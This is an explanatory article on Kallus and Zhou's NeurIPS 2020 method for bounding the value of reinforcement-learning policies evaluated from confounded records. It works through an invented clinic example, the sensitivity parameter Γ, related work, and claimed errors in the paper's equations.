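# Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou on evaluating reinforcement learning policies from confounded data

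## Why recorded decisions can misjudge a new policy

Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou presented *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference. The paper is about evaluating a rule for repeated decisions, such as when to give a drug, from records of decisions that other people made for reasons the records leave out. Because such records don't determine how well the new rule would do, Kallus and Zhou compute the lowest and highest values of its performance that fit both the records and a stated limit on how much the missing reasons mattered. Kallus is an associate professor at Cornell Tech and a research director at Netflix, according to Stanford Data Science. Zhou was a doctoral student with Kallus at Cornell and is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California.

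### Policies, values and hidden confounders

Kallus and Zhou model repeated decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In medicine, the state might be a patient's condition at a daily check, and the action that day's treatment. Each state has a reward, a number for how good that state is. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its long-run average value is the average reward per period as the number of periods grows without limit. They assume that the process is ergodic, which means roughly that it keeps returning to all its states, so this average approaches a fixed value that does not depend on the patient's starting state.

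Reinforcement learning ordinarily finds a good policy by trying actions and watching the results. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can be expensive or dangerous, and give healthcare as an example of both. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns a policy from recorded data alone. The policy still has to be judged before anyone uses it. Off-policy evaluation does this by estimating the value of one policy, the evaluation policy, from data that another policy, the behaviour policy, produced. Medical researchers already work this way. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* describes a drug policy learned from hospital records, with an estimated improvement in outcomes that a prospective study still needs to confirm.

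Hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the recorded action and the next state, can bias the evaluation of a new policy. Clinicians act on what they see and what patients tell them, but little of this reaches the electronic record, as Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. In one of their examples, undiagnosed heart failure can delay both the diagnosis of sepsis and the antibiotics, while also making the sepsis harder to survive. Comparing early with late antibiotics in the records then partly means comparing patients without heart failure to patients with it.

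Most methods of off-policy evaluation assume no hidden confounders. This assumption often fails in healthcare, and Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021) note in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* that it can't be tested from the data.

### An invented clinic

A small example shows how large the error can be. It is an illustration with made-up numbers.

A patient is either Good (reward 1) or Bad (reward 0) in each period, so the value of a policy is the long-run share of periods in which the patient is Good. Each period also has a severity, mild or severe, decided by a new flip of a fair coin. Clinicians see the severity but do not record it. They treat with probability 3/4 in severe periods and 1/4 in mild ones, so they treat half the time overall. The table gives the chance that the patient is Good in the next period.

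| Current state | Action | Mild day | Severe day | Frequency in the records | True chance if severity played no part in the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Treat | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Good | Wait | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Bad | Treat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Bad | Wait | 0.4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Treatment helps on both mild and severe days, from both Good and Bad, but the recorded frequencies hide this. Three quarters of the treated days were severe, so the recorded success rate of treatment from Good is ¾ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.9 = 0.60. Under a policy that treats everybody, only half the treated days would be severe, and the success rate from Good would be ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70. The records overstate the success of waiting, because clinicians mostly waited on mild days, and from Good they even make waiting look better than treating.

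To turn these chances into a long-run value, let x be the long-run share of periods spent in Good, p the chance of staying in Good, and q the chance of moving from Bad to Good. Each period in Good follows either a Good period or a Bad one, so x = x·p + (1 − x)·q, which gives x = q / (1 − p + q).

If the evaluation policy is "always treat", an analyst who trusts the recorded frequencies uses p = 0.6 and q = 0.3 and gets 0.3/0.7 = 0.429. The true chances are 0.7 and 0.4, so the true value is 0.4/0.7 = 0.571. Current practice has p = 0.625 and q = 0.3, which gives 0.444. This figure is correct because the records come from current practice. The analyst therefore concludes that treating everyone would do slightly worse than the clinicians do now, when it would do a good deal better. For "never treat", the analyst overestimates the value, getting 0.462 when the true value is 0.286, so the naive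 estimates rank the three policies in reverse order.

### More records of the same kind

A larger sample would not fix this problem. With 10,000 treated periods that began in Good, the recorded success rate would have a standard error of about 0.005. The analyst would be nearly certain, correctly, that the success rate among the patients whom clinicians chose to treat is between 0.59 and 0.61, but would still not know what the rate would be if everybody were treated.

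In a second hypothetical clinic, severity has no effect on the outcome, and the frequencies in the table's fifth column are the true chances on every day. Clinicians treat half the time, as before. Every possible sequence of states and actions has the same probability in this clinic's records as in the first clinic's. Yet "always treat" is worth 0.429 in the second clinic and 0.571 in the first. The value is called unidentifiable because no amount of data can distinguish two cases that generate identical data.

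Shi and colleagues found the same persistent error in a simulation with 10,000 recorded histories of 100 periods each. When the hidden state influenced the recorded actions, the true value was 4.94 and the naive estimate was 7.0. Reversing the direction of that influence gave a true value of 5.03 and an estimate of about 3.01. The naive estimate was accurate only when the hidden state had no influence on the action, at 5.00 against a true value of 4.99.

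### The two methods that the paper joins

Kallus and Zhou built on two papers from 2018, the first of which was their own. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) dealt with a single decision and started from the standard correction by weights. Suppose the question is only how a patient who is Good today would fare tomorrow under treatment. Clinicians treated half of such patients, so the standard method gives each treated record a weight of 2, the inverse of the treatment probability, to make it represent untreated patients too. In the invented clinic, this just gives 0.60. The correct weights depend on severity. They are 4/3 for a severe day, when the probability of treatment was 3/4, and 4 for a mild day. These weights give 0.70, but an analyst who cannot see severity cannot apply them.

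The 2018 paper lets every weight vary within an interval around its recorded value. A limit on how far hidden information may shift the odds of treatment sets the width of the interval. For each candidate policy, the method finds the least favourable weights. It then picks the policy that does best against a baseline, such as current care, under these worst-case weights. If the limit is right and the baseline is among the candidates, the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with more data.

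Kallus and Zhou's case study used the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy in parallel. The observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but the trial had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously more frequent in that group. The observational data made the treatment look better than it was, the opposite of the error in the invented clinic. An analyst will often not know the direction of the error in advance.

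The obvious way to handle repeated decisions is to multiply together one weight per decision, but the product soon becomes extreme. Evaluating "always treat" in the clinic gives each treated period a weight of 2 and each untreated period a weight of 0. Over 20 periods, a patient's history counts only if the clinicians treated every time. That happens in about one history in a million, and that history gets a weight of about a million. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. The variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of periods, and with no last period the weight may not even be well defined.

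Their remedy was to weight states rather than histories. The density ratio, w, is the share of time the evaluation policy spends in a state in the long run, divided by the behaviour policy's share. In the clinic, the patient is Good in 4/7 of periods under "always treat" and 4/9 under current practice, so w(Good) is 9/7, or about 1.29, and w(Bad) is about 0.77. Multiplying each recorded reward by the ratio for its state and averaging gives 4/9 × 9/7 = 0.571, however long the records run. Liu and colleagues give the example of a circle of states in which one policy tends to step clockwise and the other, with the same probability, anticlockwise. The products of weights explode, but w is 1 everywhere because both policies visit every state equally often.

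Nobody has observed the evaluation policy at work, so w has to come from the records too. Liu and colleagues use a balance condition. For every next state s′,

w(s′) = E[ w(s) · π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s) | s′ ],

where π_e and π_b are the evaluation and behaviour policies and the average E runs over the recorded states and actions that led to s′. In words, the visits that the evaluation policy pays to a state must equal the flow into it from all the states before. Together with the requirement that w average to 1, the condition pins the ratio down.

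It does so correctly only if π_b fully describes how clinicians chose. With the recorded treatment probability of 1/2, the solution for the clinic is 0.96 for Good and 1.03 for Bad, which again gives the wrong value of 0.429. The 2020 paper combines the two methods. Kallus and Zhou keep the balance condition but use treatment probabilities that depend on the hidden confounder. Since those probabilities are unknown, they let them vary within limits, as they had done for the single decision. Different admissible probabilities give different density ratios and so different values of the policy, and the lowest and highest of these values are the bounds.

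### Exact values from stronger assumptions

Other researchers still aim for a single number and rely on assumptions to get it. Some use proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. In the clinic, a temperature reading that tends to be higher on severe days might serve as a proxy. Shi and colleagues use "bridge functions" of the recorded variables. Averaged over the proxies, these functions reproduce the weights or values that an analyst could compute if the hidden state were visible. The observations must be informative enough for this to work. When everything is discrete, this means that the rank of a certain matrix must be as large as the number of hidden states. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, rely on a similar invertibility condition to recover expected rewards, and then build on this result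 to construct a model for planning. Kallus and Zhou observe that an earlier method of this family, by Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, has a condition that in a sense requires a proxy for every hidden confounder.

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2021) also did this more demanding kind of work in *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders*. They start from a latent-variable model, which describes how the hidden variable relates to the recorded states and actions. Their motivating example is a phone app that advises people with type 1 diabetes when to inject insulin. Unrecorded meals and exercise affect both when people inject and their blood glucose.

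In the invented clinic, an analyst who had such a model and knew the severity probabilities could calculate that a treated period going from Good to Good was severe with probability 0.625, and one going from Good to Bad with probability 0.94. Averaging the correct weights, 4/3 for severe periods and 4 for the rest, with these probabilities gives about 2.33 for the first kind of period and 1.5 for the second, instead of 2 for both. Using these averaged weights in the balance condition gives the true density ratio, and from it the true value of 0.571.

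But Bennett and colleagues take the latent-variable model as given and leave fitting it to others. The model could not be determined from the clinic's records, because the second clinic has the same records but a different model, under which the same procedure would return 0.429. The choice between the two numbers would depend entirely on which model was assumed. Kallus and Zhou make no assumption about what the hidden variable is or how it is distributed. They restrict only how it behaves over time and how strongly it can influence the choice of action.

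## What the method assumes about the hidden information

### A fresh draw in each period

In the invented clinic, severity is a new coin flip in each period, so half of all Good periods are severe under any policy. Periods that are both Good and severe make up 2/7 of the total under "always treat" and 2/9 under current practice. The ratio of these shares is 9/7, the same as for Good and mild periods and for Good periods overall, so one density ratio per observed state is enough even though the analyst can't see severity.

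Kallus and Zhou assume that this holds in general. Write p_e(s, u) for the long-run share of periods that the evaluation policy spends in observed state s with hidden value u, and p_b(s, u) for the behaviour policy's share. Their Assumption 2, "memoryless unobserved confounding", is that

p_e(s, u) / p_b(s, u) = p_e(s, u′) / p_b(s, u′)

for every state s and all hidden values u and u′. The common value is the density ratio w(s).

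To see when this is true, split the ratio into two factors:

p_e(s, u) / p_b(s, u) = [p_e(s) / p_b(s)] × [p_e(u|s) / p_b(u|s)].

Only the second factor involves u. It is the same for every u exactly when patients in a given observed state have the same mix of hidden values under both policies, in which case it equals 1. This is guaranteed if u is drawn anew in each period from a distribution that depends at most on the current state, because then no policy can alter the mix. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, give an accident in the middle of treatment as a medical example and a supply shock that moves the oil price as an economic one.

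Kallus and Zhou's sufficient condition, Lemma 1, is narrower than it needs to be. It requires the probability of moving to a given next state and next hidden value to be the same for every next hidden value. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that this seems to make the hidden variable uniform, which is unrealistic, and later suggested requiring only that the draws be independent. The reviewer was right. The invented clinic meets the lemma's condition only because its coin is fair. If 30% of periods were severe, the condition would fail but Assumption 2 would still hold. The published paper kept the lemma unchanged. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's later paper, *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (2023), has a better version, which lets the next hidden value depend on the state it accompanies but on nothing earlier.

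### Why a fixed trait does not qualify

In the July 2020 preprint, Kallus and Zhou also claimed that Assumption 2 holds when each person has a hidden trait that never changes, such as socio-economic status or attitudes to risk and toxicity. This would have made the method much more widely applicable, since much of what medical records omit about a patient stays the same for years.

The claim is wrong in general. A policy can't change how many patients have a fixed trait, so p_e(s, u) = p(u) · p_e(s|u), and likewise for the behaviour policy. The p(u) cancels and leaves

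p_e(s, u) / p_b(s, u) = p_e(s|u) / p_b(s|u),

which varies with u whenever a change of policy affects some kinds of patient more than others. As an illustration, suppose that severity in the invented clinic were permanent, with half the patients always mild and half always severe, and that everything else stayed the same.

| Permanent severity | Share of periods Good, "always treat" | Share of periods Good, current practice | Density ratio for Good | Density ratio for Bad |
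|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.857 | 0.720 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Severe | 0.286 | 0.207 | 1.38 | 0.90 |

No single ratio fits both rows. The mix of patients also changes with the policy. Mild patients account for 26% of Bad periods under current practice and 17% under "always treat". A fixed trait also conflicts with the assumption of ergodicity, because a severe patient never becomes mild, so the long-run average depends on which patient one follows.

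The reviewer who objected to Lemma 1 also asked for a derivation of this claim. After the authors' response, the reviewer accepted it, reasoning that the problem reduces to a standard MDP once the trait is fixed. That is true, but each value of the trait gives a different MDP with its own density ratio. Kallus and Zhou dropped the claim from the published version. Its abstract no longer mentions baseline confounders, and its causal diagram shows only fresh draws of the confounder. However, the paper still says that the assumption essentially excludes confounders "influenced by past actions". Past actions don't influence a fixed trait, so a reader who relied on that remark could still apply the method where it fails.

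### How far hidden information may shift the odds

The second restriction concerns the choice of action. Let π be the recorded probability of an action in some state, averaged over the hidden variable, and let ρ be its probability when the hidden variable has a particular value. Kallus and Zhou use the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It limits the ratio between the two odds:

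1/Γ ≤ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)] ≤ Γ.

With Γ = 1, the hidden variable does not affect the action. With Γ = 3, it can at most triple the odds of an action or cut them to a third.

The method works with inverse probabilities, since those are the weights in the balance condition. The odds of an action are ρ/(1 − ρ), and turning them upside down gives 1/ρ − 1. The model therefore keeps 1/ρ − 1 between (1/π − 1)/Γ and Γ(1/π − 1). Adding 1 throughout gives

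1/(Γπ) + 1 − 1/Γ ≤ 1/ρ ≤ Γ/π + 1 − Γ.

In the invented clinic, π is 0.5. With Γ = 3, the lower limit on the inverse of the true treatment probability is 2/3 + 1 − 1/3 = 1.33 and the upper limit is 6 + 1 − 3 = 4, so the probability itself lies between 0.25 and 0.75. These are exactly the clinicians' probabilities on mild and severe days, so 3 is the smallest Γ whose range includes both.

The preprint and the published paper both swap the labels on these two limits. As printed, 1/ρ would have to be at least 4 and at most 1.33, which is impossible. The odds-ratio condition is correct in both versions, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou later give the limits in the right order.

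The same Γ allows much larger weights for rare actions. If clinicians treat only 10% of the time, the recorded weight for treatment is 10, and with Γ = 3 the true weight can be anywhere from 4 to 28. But the model doesn't limit how strongly the hidden variable affects the patient. The variable could completely determine the next state and Γ could still be close to 1, provided that clinicians hardly reacted to it.

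### Choosing Γ

An analyst can't determine Γ from the records. The two invented clinics have the same records, but the first requires Γ = 3. In the second, severity has no effect on outcomes, so the analyst can ignore it and use Γ = 1.

Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that Kallus and Zhou did not significantly discuss how to choose Γ, what range might be reasonable, or what an analyst would need to know to set it. The reviewer granted that all work of this kind shares the difficulty. The published version advises seeing how conclusions change over "reasonable ranges" of Γ, but still gives no procedure for choosing it.

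Bruns-Smith and Zhou, who use the same sensitivity model to learn policies as well as evaluate them, describe a common way to choose Γ by comparing the hidden variable with recorded ones. Suppose that smoking, which the records include, has an effective Γ of 1.5. A practitioner who believes that no hidden variable has twice the explanatory power of smoking might then choose Γ = 3. The figure of 1.5 could arise if half the patients in the invented clinic smoke, and clinicians treat 60% of smokers and 40% of the rest. The overall odds of treatment are then 1 and the smokers' odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so smoking has a Γ of 1.5.

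Comparing Γ with the effect of a recorded variable gives doctors something they can debate, which a bare number does not. They still have to judge what "twice as strong" means. Doubling an odds ratio of 1.5 gives 3, but odds ratios multiply, so a variable with twice the effect on the logarithm of the odds would have a Γ of only 1.5² = 2.25. A weak recorded variable also doesn't show that the unrecorded ones are weak, because clinicians may respond most strongly to things that nobody writes down.

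Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions. They also use what they call design sensitivity, the value of Γ at which the bounds cross a reference point such as the value of current practice. Someone then only has to judge whether hidden influence that large is plausible.

### When hidden information persists

Kallus and Zhou argue that Assumption 2 is necessary because, if confounders could change over time and depend on the past in any way, an analyst might have to be "exponentially conservative". In the preprint's appendix, they consider the product of weights over a whole history. In the invented clinic with Γ = 3, the correct weight for a treated period is between two thirds and twice the recorded one. Over 20 treated periods, if each weight can vary freely, the correct product is between 0.0003 and about a million times the recorded product. This shows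 that one way of computing bounds makes them too wide to be useful, but it doesn't show that no other way could work.

Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the bias itself grows quickly with the number of decisions. A single coin flip sets a hidden value for an entire episode. The reward is 1 after heads and 0 after tails, regardless of the actions taken. The decision-maker takes action 1 with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) after heads and 1/(1 + √Γ) after tails. Over T decisions, histories made up entirely of action 1 are then Γ^(T/2) times as likely after heads as after tails. With Γ = 2 and ten decisions, the factor is 32, and an analyst who ignores the coin would value "always take action 1" at 0.97, when its true value is 0.5. Assumption 2 would exclude this example because the hidden value lasts for the whole episode.

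Namkoong and colleagues respond by allowing confounding at only one decision, at a known time. They imagine a hospital where a senior doctor makes the first decision partly on unrecorded impressions, and staff then follow protocols based on recorded measurements. The hidden variable may affect everything later, but only through that first decision. This assumption suits short episodes whose rules change over time, which Kallus and Zhou's long-run averages do not cover. It also provides a useful minimum test, because a conclusion that fails with one confounded decision will also fail with confounding at all of them.

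Kallus and Zhou tested their method on a sepsis simulator with five decisions, where a hidden condition affected only the first choice of antibiotics. The true Γ was 5. For any assumed Γ up to 5.6, their bounds showed that giving antibiotics at once was better than withholding them. A cruder bound, which divides positive rewards by Γ and multiplies negative ones by it, could no longer separate the two policies when the assumed Γ reached 1.75. In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, standard methods ranked the worse of two policies higher even though the true Γ was only 2. The new bound at Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage.

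These values are on a different scale from Kallus and Zhou's. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds of treatment under one hidden value with the odds under another, whereas Kallus and Zhou compare them with the odds in the recorded data, which average over the hidden values. In the invented clinic, the odds of treatment are 3 on severe days and 1/3 on mild ones, so Γ is 3 by Kallus and Zhou's definition and 9 by Namkoong and colleagues'. The sepsis simulation's Γ of 5 would be about 2.2 on Kallus and Zhou's scale if the two levels of its hidden condition were equally common.

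Kausik and colleagues examine more systematically what each restriction achieves. Their first theorem concerns memoryless confounders, and for it they construct two environments that produce identical records. For example, suppose action 1 leads to a state worth 1 on lucky days and to a state worth 0 on unlucky days. In the first environment, 60% of days are lucky, and the decision-maker takes action 1 on 40% of lucky days and 60% of unlucky ones. In the second, 40% of days are lucky, and the decision-maker takes action 1 on 60% of lucky days and 40% of unlucky ones. In both environments, action 1 is taken on a lucky day 24% of the time and on an unlucky day 24% of the time, so it succeeds in half of its recorded attempts. Yet the policy "always take action 1" earns 0.6 per period in the first environment and 0.4 in the second. Γ is only about 1.6 in this example.

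Over 100 periods, the two totals differ by 20. In general, the gap in total reward grows in proportion to the number of periods, even under a limit on Γ. The gap in Kallus and Zhou's average reward per period therefore stays constant, and no amount of data can close it. If Γ has no limit, the gap can cover almost the whole range of possible rewards, and no lower bound on the value would be informative. Kausik and colleagues also show that for small departures from Γ = 1, the error in total reward of a standard method, fitted Q-evaluation, grows at most with the square of the number of periods, much more slowly than the exponential growth in the coin example.

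Without memorylessness, a limit on Γ gives no such protection. In their Theorem 6, Kausik and colleagues construct a process where Γ = 1, so the hidden variable doesn't affect the choice of action, and the evaluation policy is never more than twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take any action. The true total reward grows in proportion to the number of periods, but the estimate from fitted Q-evaluation grows only with the logarithm of that number, even with infinite data. Any method whose lower bound is below that estimate does at least as badly, though the theorem doesn't rule out that a quite different method could do better.

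A variant of the invented clinic shows how hidden information can make an estimate wrong even when it doesn't influence any decision. Suppose that treating a patient today makes tomorrow mild, that waiting makes it severe, and that clinicians treat at random half the time. Under "always treat", every day would be mild, and the value would be 0.6/0.7 = 0.857. But half the days in the records are severe, so the recorded frequencies give 0.588. With Γ = 1, Kallus and Zhou's range would contain only this incorrect value.

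Fixed traits are more promising because they leave a pattern in each patient's history. Kausik and colleagues cluster the histories, evaluate the policy within each cluster and average the results, weighted by cluster size. In the clinic with permanent severity, mild patients are Good in 72% of periods and severe ones in 21%, so long records would separate the two groups. Averaging the policy's values in those groups, 0.857 and 0.286, would give the correct value of 0.571.

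Kausik and colleagues' Theorem 7 guarantees an accurate estimate with enough data if the analyst supplies the number of clusters and the records cover the states and actions that the new policy would use. Histories must also be long compared with the time a patient takes to settle into a long-run pattern, and any two traits must lead to clearly different transitions somewhere that both kinds of patient often visit. In a test on the same sepsis simulator, Kausik and colleagues hid each patient's diabetes status and withheld glucose levels during clustering because these would have revealed it. Their method clearly outperformed standard ones that ignored the hidden trait.

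### What the records can check

The second NeurIPS critic also objected that Kallus and Zhou's assumptions seem untestable because they involve unobserved variables. Memorylessness, however, can be partly tested. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that if it holds, the next state in the recorded data must not depend on anything earlier, given the current state and action.

An analyst can check this by grouping the records by earlier states and treatments. In the original invented clinic, treated patients who are Good today stay Good 60% of the time, whatever happened yesterday. If severity were permanent, the figure would be 78% for those who were also Good yesterday and 60% for those who were Bad. If yesterday's treatment determined today's severity, it would be 90% for patients treated yesterday and 50% for the rest. An analyst who found differences like these would have reason not to use the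 method, at least until a richer definition of the state removed them.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the confounding is memoryless. For example, a drug might do hidden damage only after 30 consecutive days of use. If clinicians decided each day by coin flip whether to treat, a run that long would occur about once in a billion attempts, so the records would look memoryless. But a policy of always treating would give every patient the drug for 30 days in a row.

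## How the bounds are derived and computed

### The balance equation with hidden information

With π_b(a|s, u), the probability of an action given the hidden value, the balance condition of Liu and colleagues becomes Lemma 2 of Kallus and Zhou. It states that, if the process is ergodic and the confounding memoryless, the density ratio w is the only function that satisfies

w(s′) = E[ w(s) · π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s, u) | s′ ] for every next state s′, and E[w(s)] = 1.

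The second condition fixes the scale of w, since doubling w everywhere would still satisfy the first. Ergodicity makes the solution unique, because an ergodic process has only one set of long-run shares.

An analyst can't evaluate the right-hand side because they don't know the probability π_b(a|s, u) or how often each hidden value occurs with each recorded state, action and next state. The average E depends on those frequencies.

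### One weight for each kind of transition

Kallus and Zhou merge the two unknowns into one. They take all the records with the same state s, action a and next state s′, and average 1/π_b(a|s, u) over the hidden values in that group. Call the result g(s, a, s′). Nothing else in the balance equation varies within the group, so the average is all the equation needs. Written with shares of the records, it becomes

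p_b(s′) · w(s′) = Σ p_b(s, a, s′) · π_e(a|s) · g(s, a, s′) · w(s),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. The records supply every p_b, and the analyst knows π_e, so only g and w are unknown. The limits that Γ puts on each inverse probability also apply to g, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers averaged.

The weight for today's action depends on tomorrow's state because tomorrow's state is a clue to today's severity. A NeurIPS reviewer had trouble with this step and asked for a fuller explanation. In the invented clinic, the correct averaged weights were 2.33 for treated patients who stay Good and 1.5 for those who turn Bad. Of 100 patients who are Good today, 70 would be Good tomorrow if clinicians treated them all. The clinicians actually treat 30 of those 70 and 20 of the other 30, so each treated patient who stays Good has to represent 70/30 patients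 and each who turns Bad has to represent 30/20. The weights differ because patients who would stay Good tend to be having a mild day, when clinicians treat less. In the second clinic, severity has no effect on outcomes, so tomorrow's state gives no information about severity and both weights are 2.

The same arithmetic gives a general relation:

p(s′|s, a) = p_b(a, s′|s) · g(s, a, s′).

The left side is the chance of moving from s to s′ if everybody in s receives action a. On the right, p_b(a, s′|s) is the recorded share of patients in s who both received a and moved to s′. For treated patients who stay Good, the equation gives 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.7. Choosing the weights g therefore amounts to choosing the transition probabilities used to evaluate the new policy. The relation is equation 19 in the appendix to Kallus and Zhou's preprint; Lemma 4 there mistakenly prints it inverted.

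After this step, there is one weight for each combination of state, action and next state, so the number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of records. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|²|A| weights. The clinic has 8, however many patients it sees, but a problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 50,000.

### The range in the invented clinic

For "always treat", only the four weights on treated transitions matter. At Γ = 3, each lies between 1.33 and 4. Half of Good patients receive treatment and 60% of those stay Good, so the share of Good patients recorded as treated and staying Good is 0.3. The weights therefore put the true chance of staying Good between 0.3 × 1.33 = 0.4 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The share recorded as treated and turning Bad is 0.2, so the chance of turning Bad is at least 0.2 × 1.33 = 0.267. Since the two chances must sum to one, the chance of staying Good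 is at most 0.733.

The same calculation from Bad gives a chance of recovery between 0.2 and 0.533. The long-run value, q / (1 − p + q), rises with both p and q. Its minimum is therefore 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25 and its maximum is 0.533 / (0.267 + 0.533) = 0.667.

| Γ | Limits on each weight | Chance of Good after treatment, from Good | Chance of Good after treatment, from Bad | Value of "always treat" |
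|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 0.667 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.333 to 0.529 |
| 3 | 1.33 to 4 | 0.4 to 0.733 | 0.2 to 0.533 | 0.25 to 0.667 |

At Γ = 1, the range is a single point, the naive estimate. At Γ = 1.5, it still excludes the true value of 0.571, because clinicians respond to severity more strongly than the analyst has allowed for. The range first includes 0.571 at a Γ of about 1.78. This is below the true Γ of 3 because severity only partly determines the outcome, and the bounds allow for hidden variables that predict it better. The value of current practice, 0.444, enters the range at a Γ of about 1.07, so even slight confounding would be enough to undo the naive conclusion that treating everyone is worse than what clinicians do now.

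Each end of the range at Γ = 3 is the value of "always treat" in a clinic that could exist. For the upper end, suppose that treatment always works on mild days, and that on severe days it works 46.7% of the time from Good and 6.7% from Bad. If clinicians treat on a quarter of mild days and three quarters of severe ones, they will record success rates of 0.6 and 0.3, as in the original clinic, but "always treat" will be worth 0.667. These clinicians withhold treatment mostly on days when it was certain to work. For the lower end, suppose instead that treatment never works on the days when clinicians tend to withhold it, and that on the other days it works 80% of the time from Good and 40% from Bad. The recorded rates are again 0.6 and 0.3, but "always treat" is worth only 0.25.

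### Testing a candidate and finding the extremes

With more than a few states, nobody could read off the range this way. Kallus and Zhou first solve an easier problem: given one candidate w, could it be the true density ratio? They look for admissible weights g that make the two sides of the balance equation agree, and measure the remaining disagreement, added up over all next states, by

F(w) = min over g of Σ | Σ p_b(s, a | s′) · w(s) · π_e(a|s) · g(s, a, s′) − w(s′) |.

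The outer sum runs over next states and the inner sum over states and actions. A candidate with an average of 1 is possible exactly when F(w) is zero (Proposition 2). Because w is fixed here, the unknown weights are only multiplied by constants and added, so the test is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly and quickly.

Under one candidate, "always treat" keeps patients Good 60% of the time. The flow into Good, 0.6p + 0.4q, must then equal 0.6. The candidate passes because p = 0.7 and q = 0.45 are both within their limits at Γ = 3 and give a flow of 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6. A candidate share of 70% fails because the largest admissible chances give a flow of 0.7 × 0.733 + 0.3 × 0.533 = 0.673, which is below the required 0.7.

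To find the bounds, the analyst has to search over w and g together. The balance equation multiplies one by the other, so the midpoint between two solutions is usually not a solution. In the clinic, if the chance of recovery from Bad is fixed at 0.2, a 0.4 chance of staying Good gives a value of 0.25, and a 0.733 chance gives 0.429. The chance midway between them, 0.567, gives a value of 0.316, not 0.339, which is the midpoint of the two values. A set that lacks such midpoints is called nonconvex. In such a set, methods that improve a solution by small steps can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

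*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) distinguishes two properties of an upper bound. It is valid if the policy's value can't exceed it under any confounding that the sensitivity model allows, and sharp if no smaller upper bound is also valid. In Theorem 1, Kallus and Zhou claim that the range an exact search would return is sharp at both ends and has no gaps, so every number in it is the policy's value in some process that fits the records and the assumptions. The invented clinic supports this, since p and q can vary continuously between the two extreme clinics.

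### Two steps that need repair

The general argument is less secure, and two of its steps don't hold as written. The meta-review reported that the NeurIPS reviewers found the paper technically sound, but two of the four said they had not checked the proofs or derivations in detail.

The more serious problem is equation 7, a constraint that Kallus and Zhou place on the weights in addition to the limits from Γ. It reads

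p_b(s′|a) = Σ p_b(s, a, s′) · g(s, a, s′),

with the sum over current states s. By equation 19, the right-hand side equals Σ p_b(s) · p(s′|s, a). This is the chance of reaching s′ if everyone receives action a for one period. The left-hand side is the recorded chance among those whom clinicians chose to give a. Confounding is precisely what makes these two numbers differ. In the clinic, 43.3% of treated patients are Good in the next period, but 53.3% would be if clinicians treated everyone once.

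Imposing equation 7 literally would exclude the correct weights. At Γ = 3, with the transition probabilities also summing to one, the range for "always treat" would shrink from 0.25–0.667 to 0.421–0.434, well below the true value of 0.571. Even without confounding, the equation can fail if clinicians treat Good and Bad patients at different rates, because its two sides then average over different mixes of patients.

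Summing equation 7 over all next states removes the error, since both sides then equal 1 for the correct weights. Kallus and Zhou may have used this summed version in at least one experiment, where they mention "action-marginal control variates". But it is weaker, because it requires only that the transition probabilities out of each state sum to one on average over the states, when they should sum to one in every state.

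The other problem is in the preprint's proof of sharpness, which takes the state-by-state sums to follow from the balance equation. Summing the balance equation over next states also constrains only an average, weighted this time by how often the evaluation policy visits each state and takes each action. For "always treat" in the two-state clinic, the two averages together do force both sums to equal one, except in the special case where w is 1 in both states. With three states they needn't. Suppose that the behaviour policy visits three states equally often and that the evaluation policy, which takes the same action everywhere, visits them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the time. Transition probabilities that sum to 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 satisfy both averages:

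(1.1 + 0.8 + 1.1)/3 = 1 and 1.1/2 + 0.8/3 + 1.1/6 = 1.

The program would allow such probabilities even though no real process has them. If the assumptions hold, the resulting range still contains the true value, because leaving out a constraint can only add candidates. However, it may be wider than the narrowest valid range.

Both steps can be fixed by replacing equation 7 with the constraint Σ p_b(a, s′|s) · g(s, a, s′) = 1 for every state and action, where the sum is over next states. This constraint is linear, so testing a candidate is still a linear program. Bruns-Smith and Zhou impose an equivalent condition, and the clinic's intervals above rely on it.

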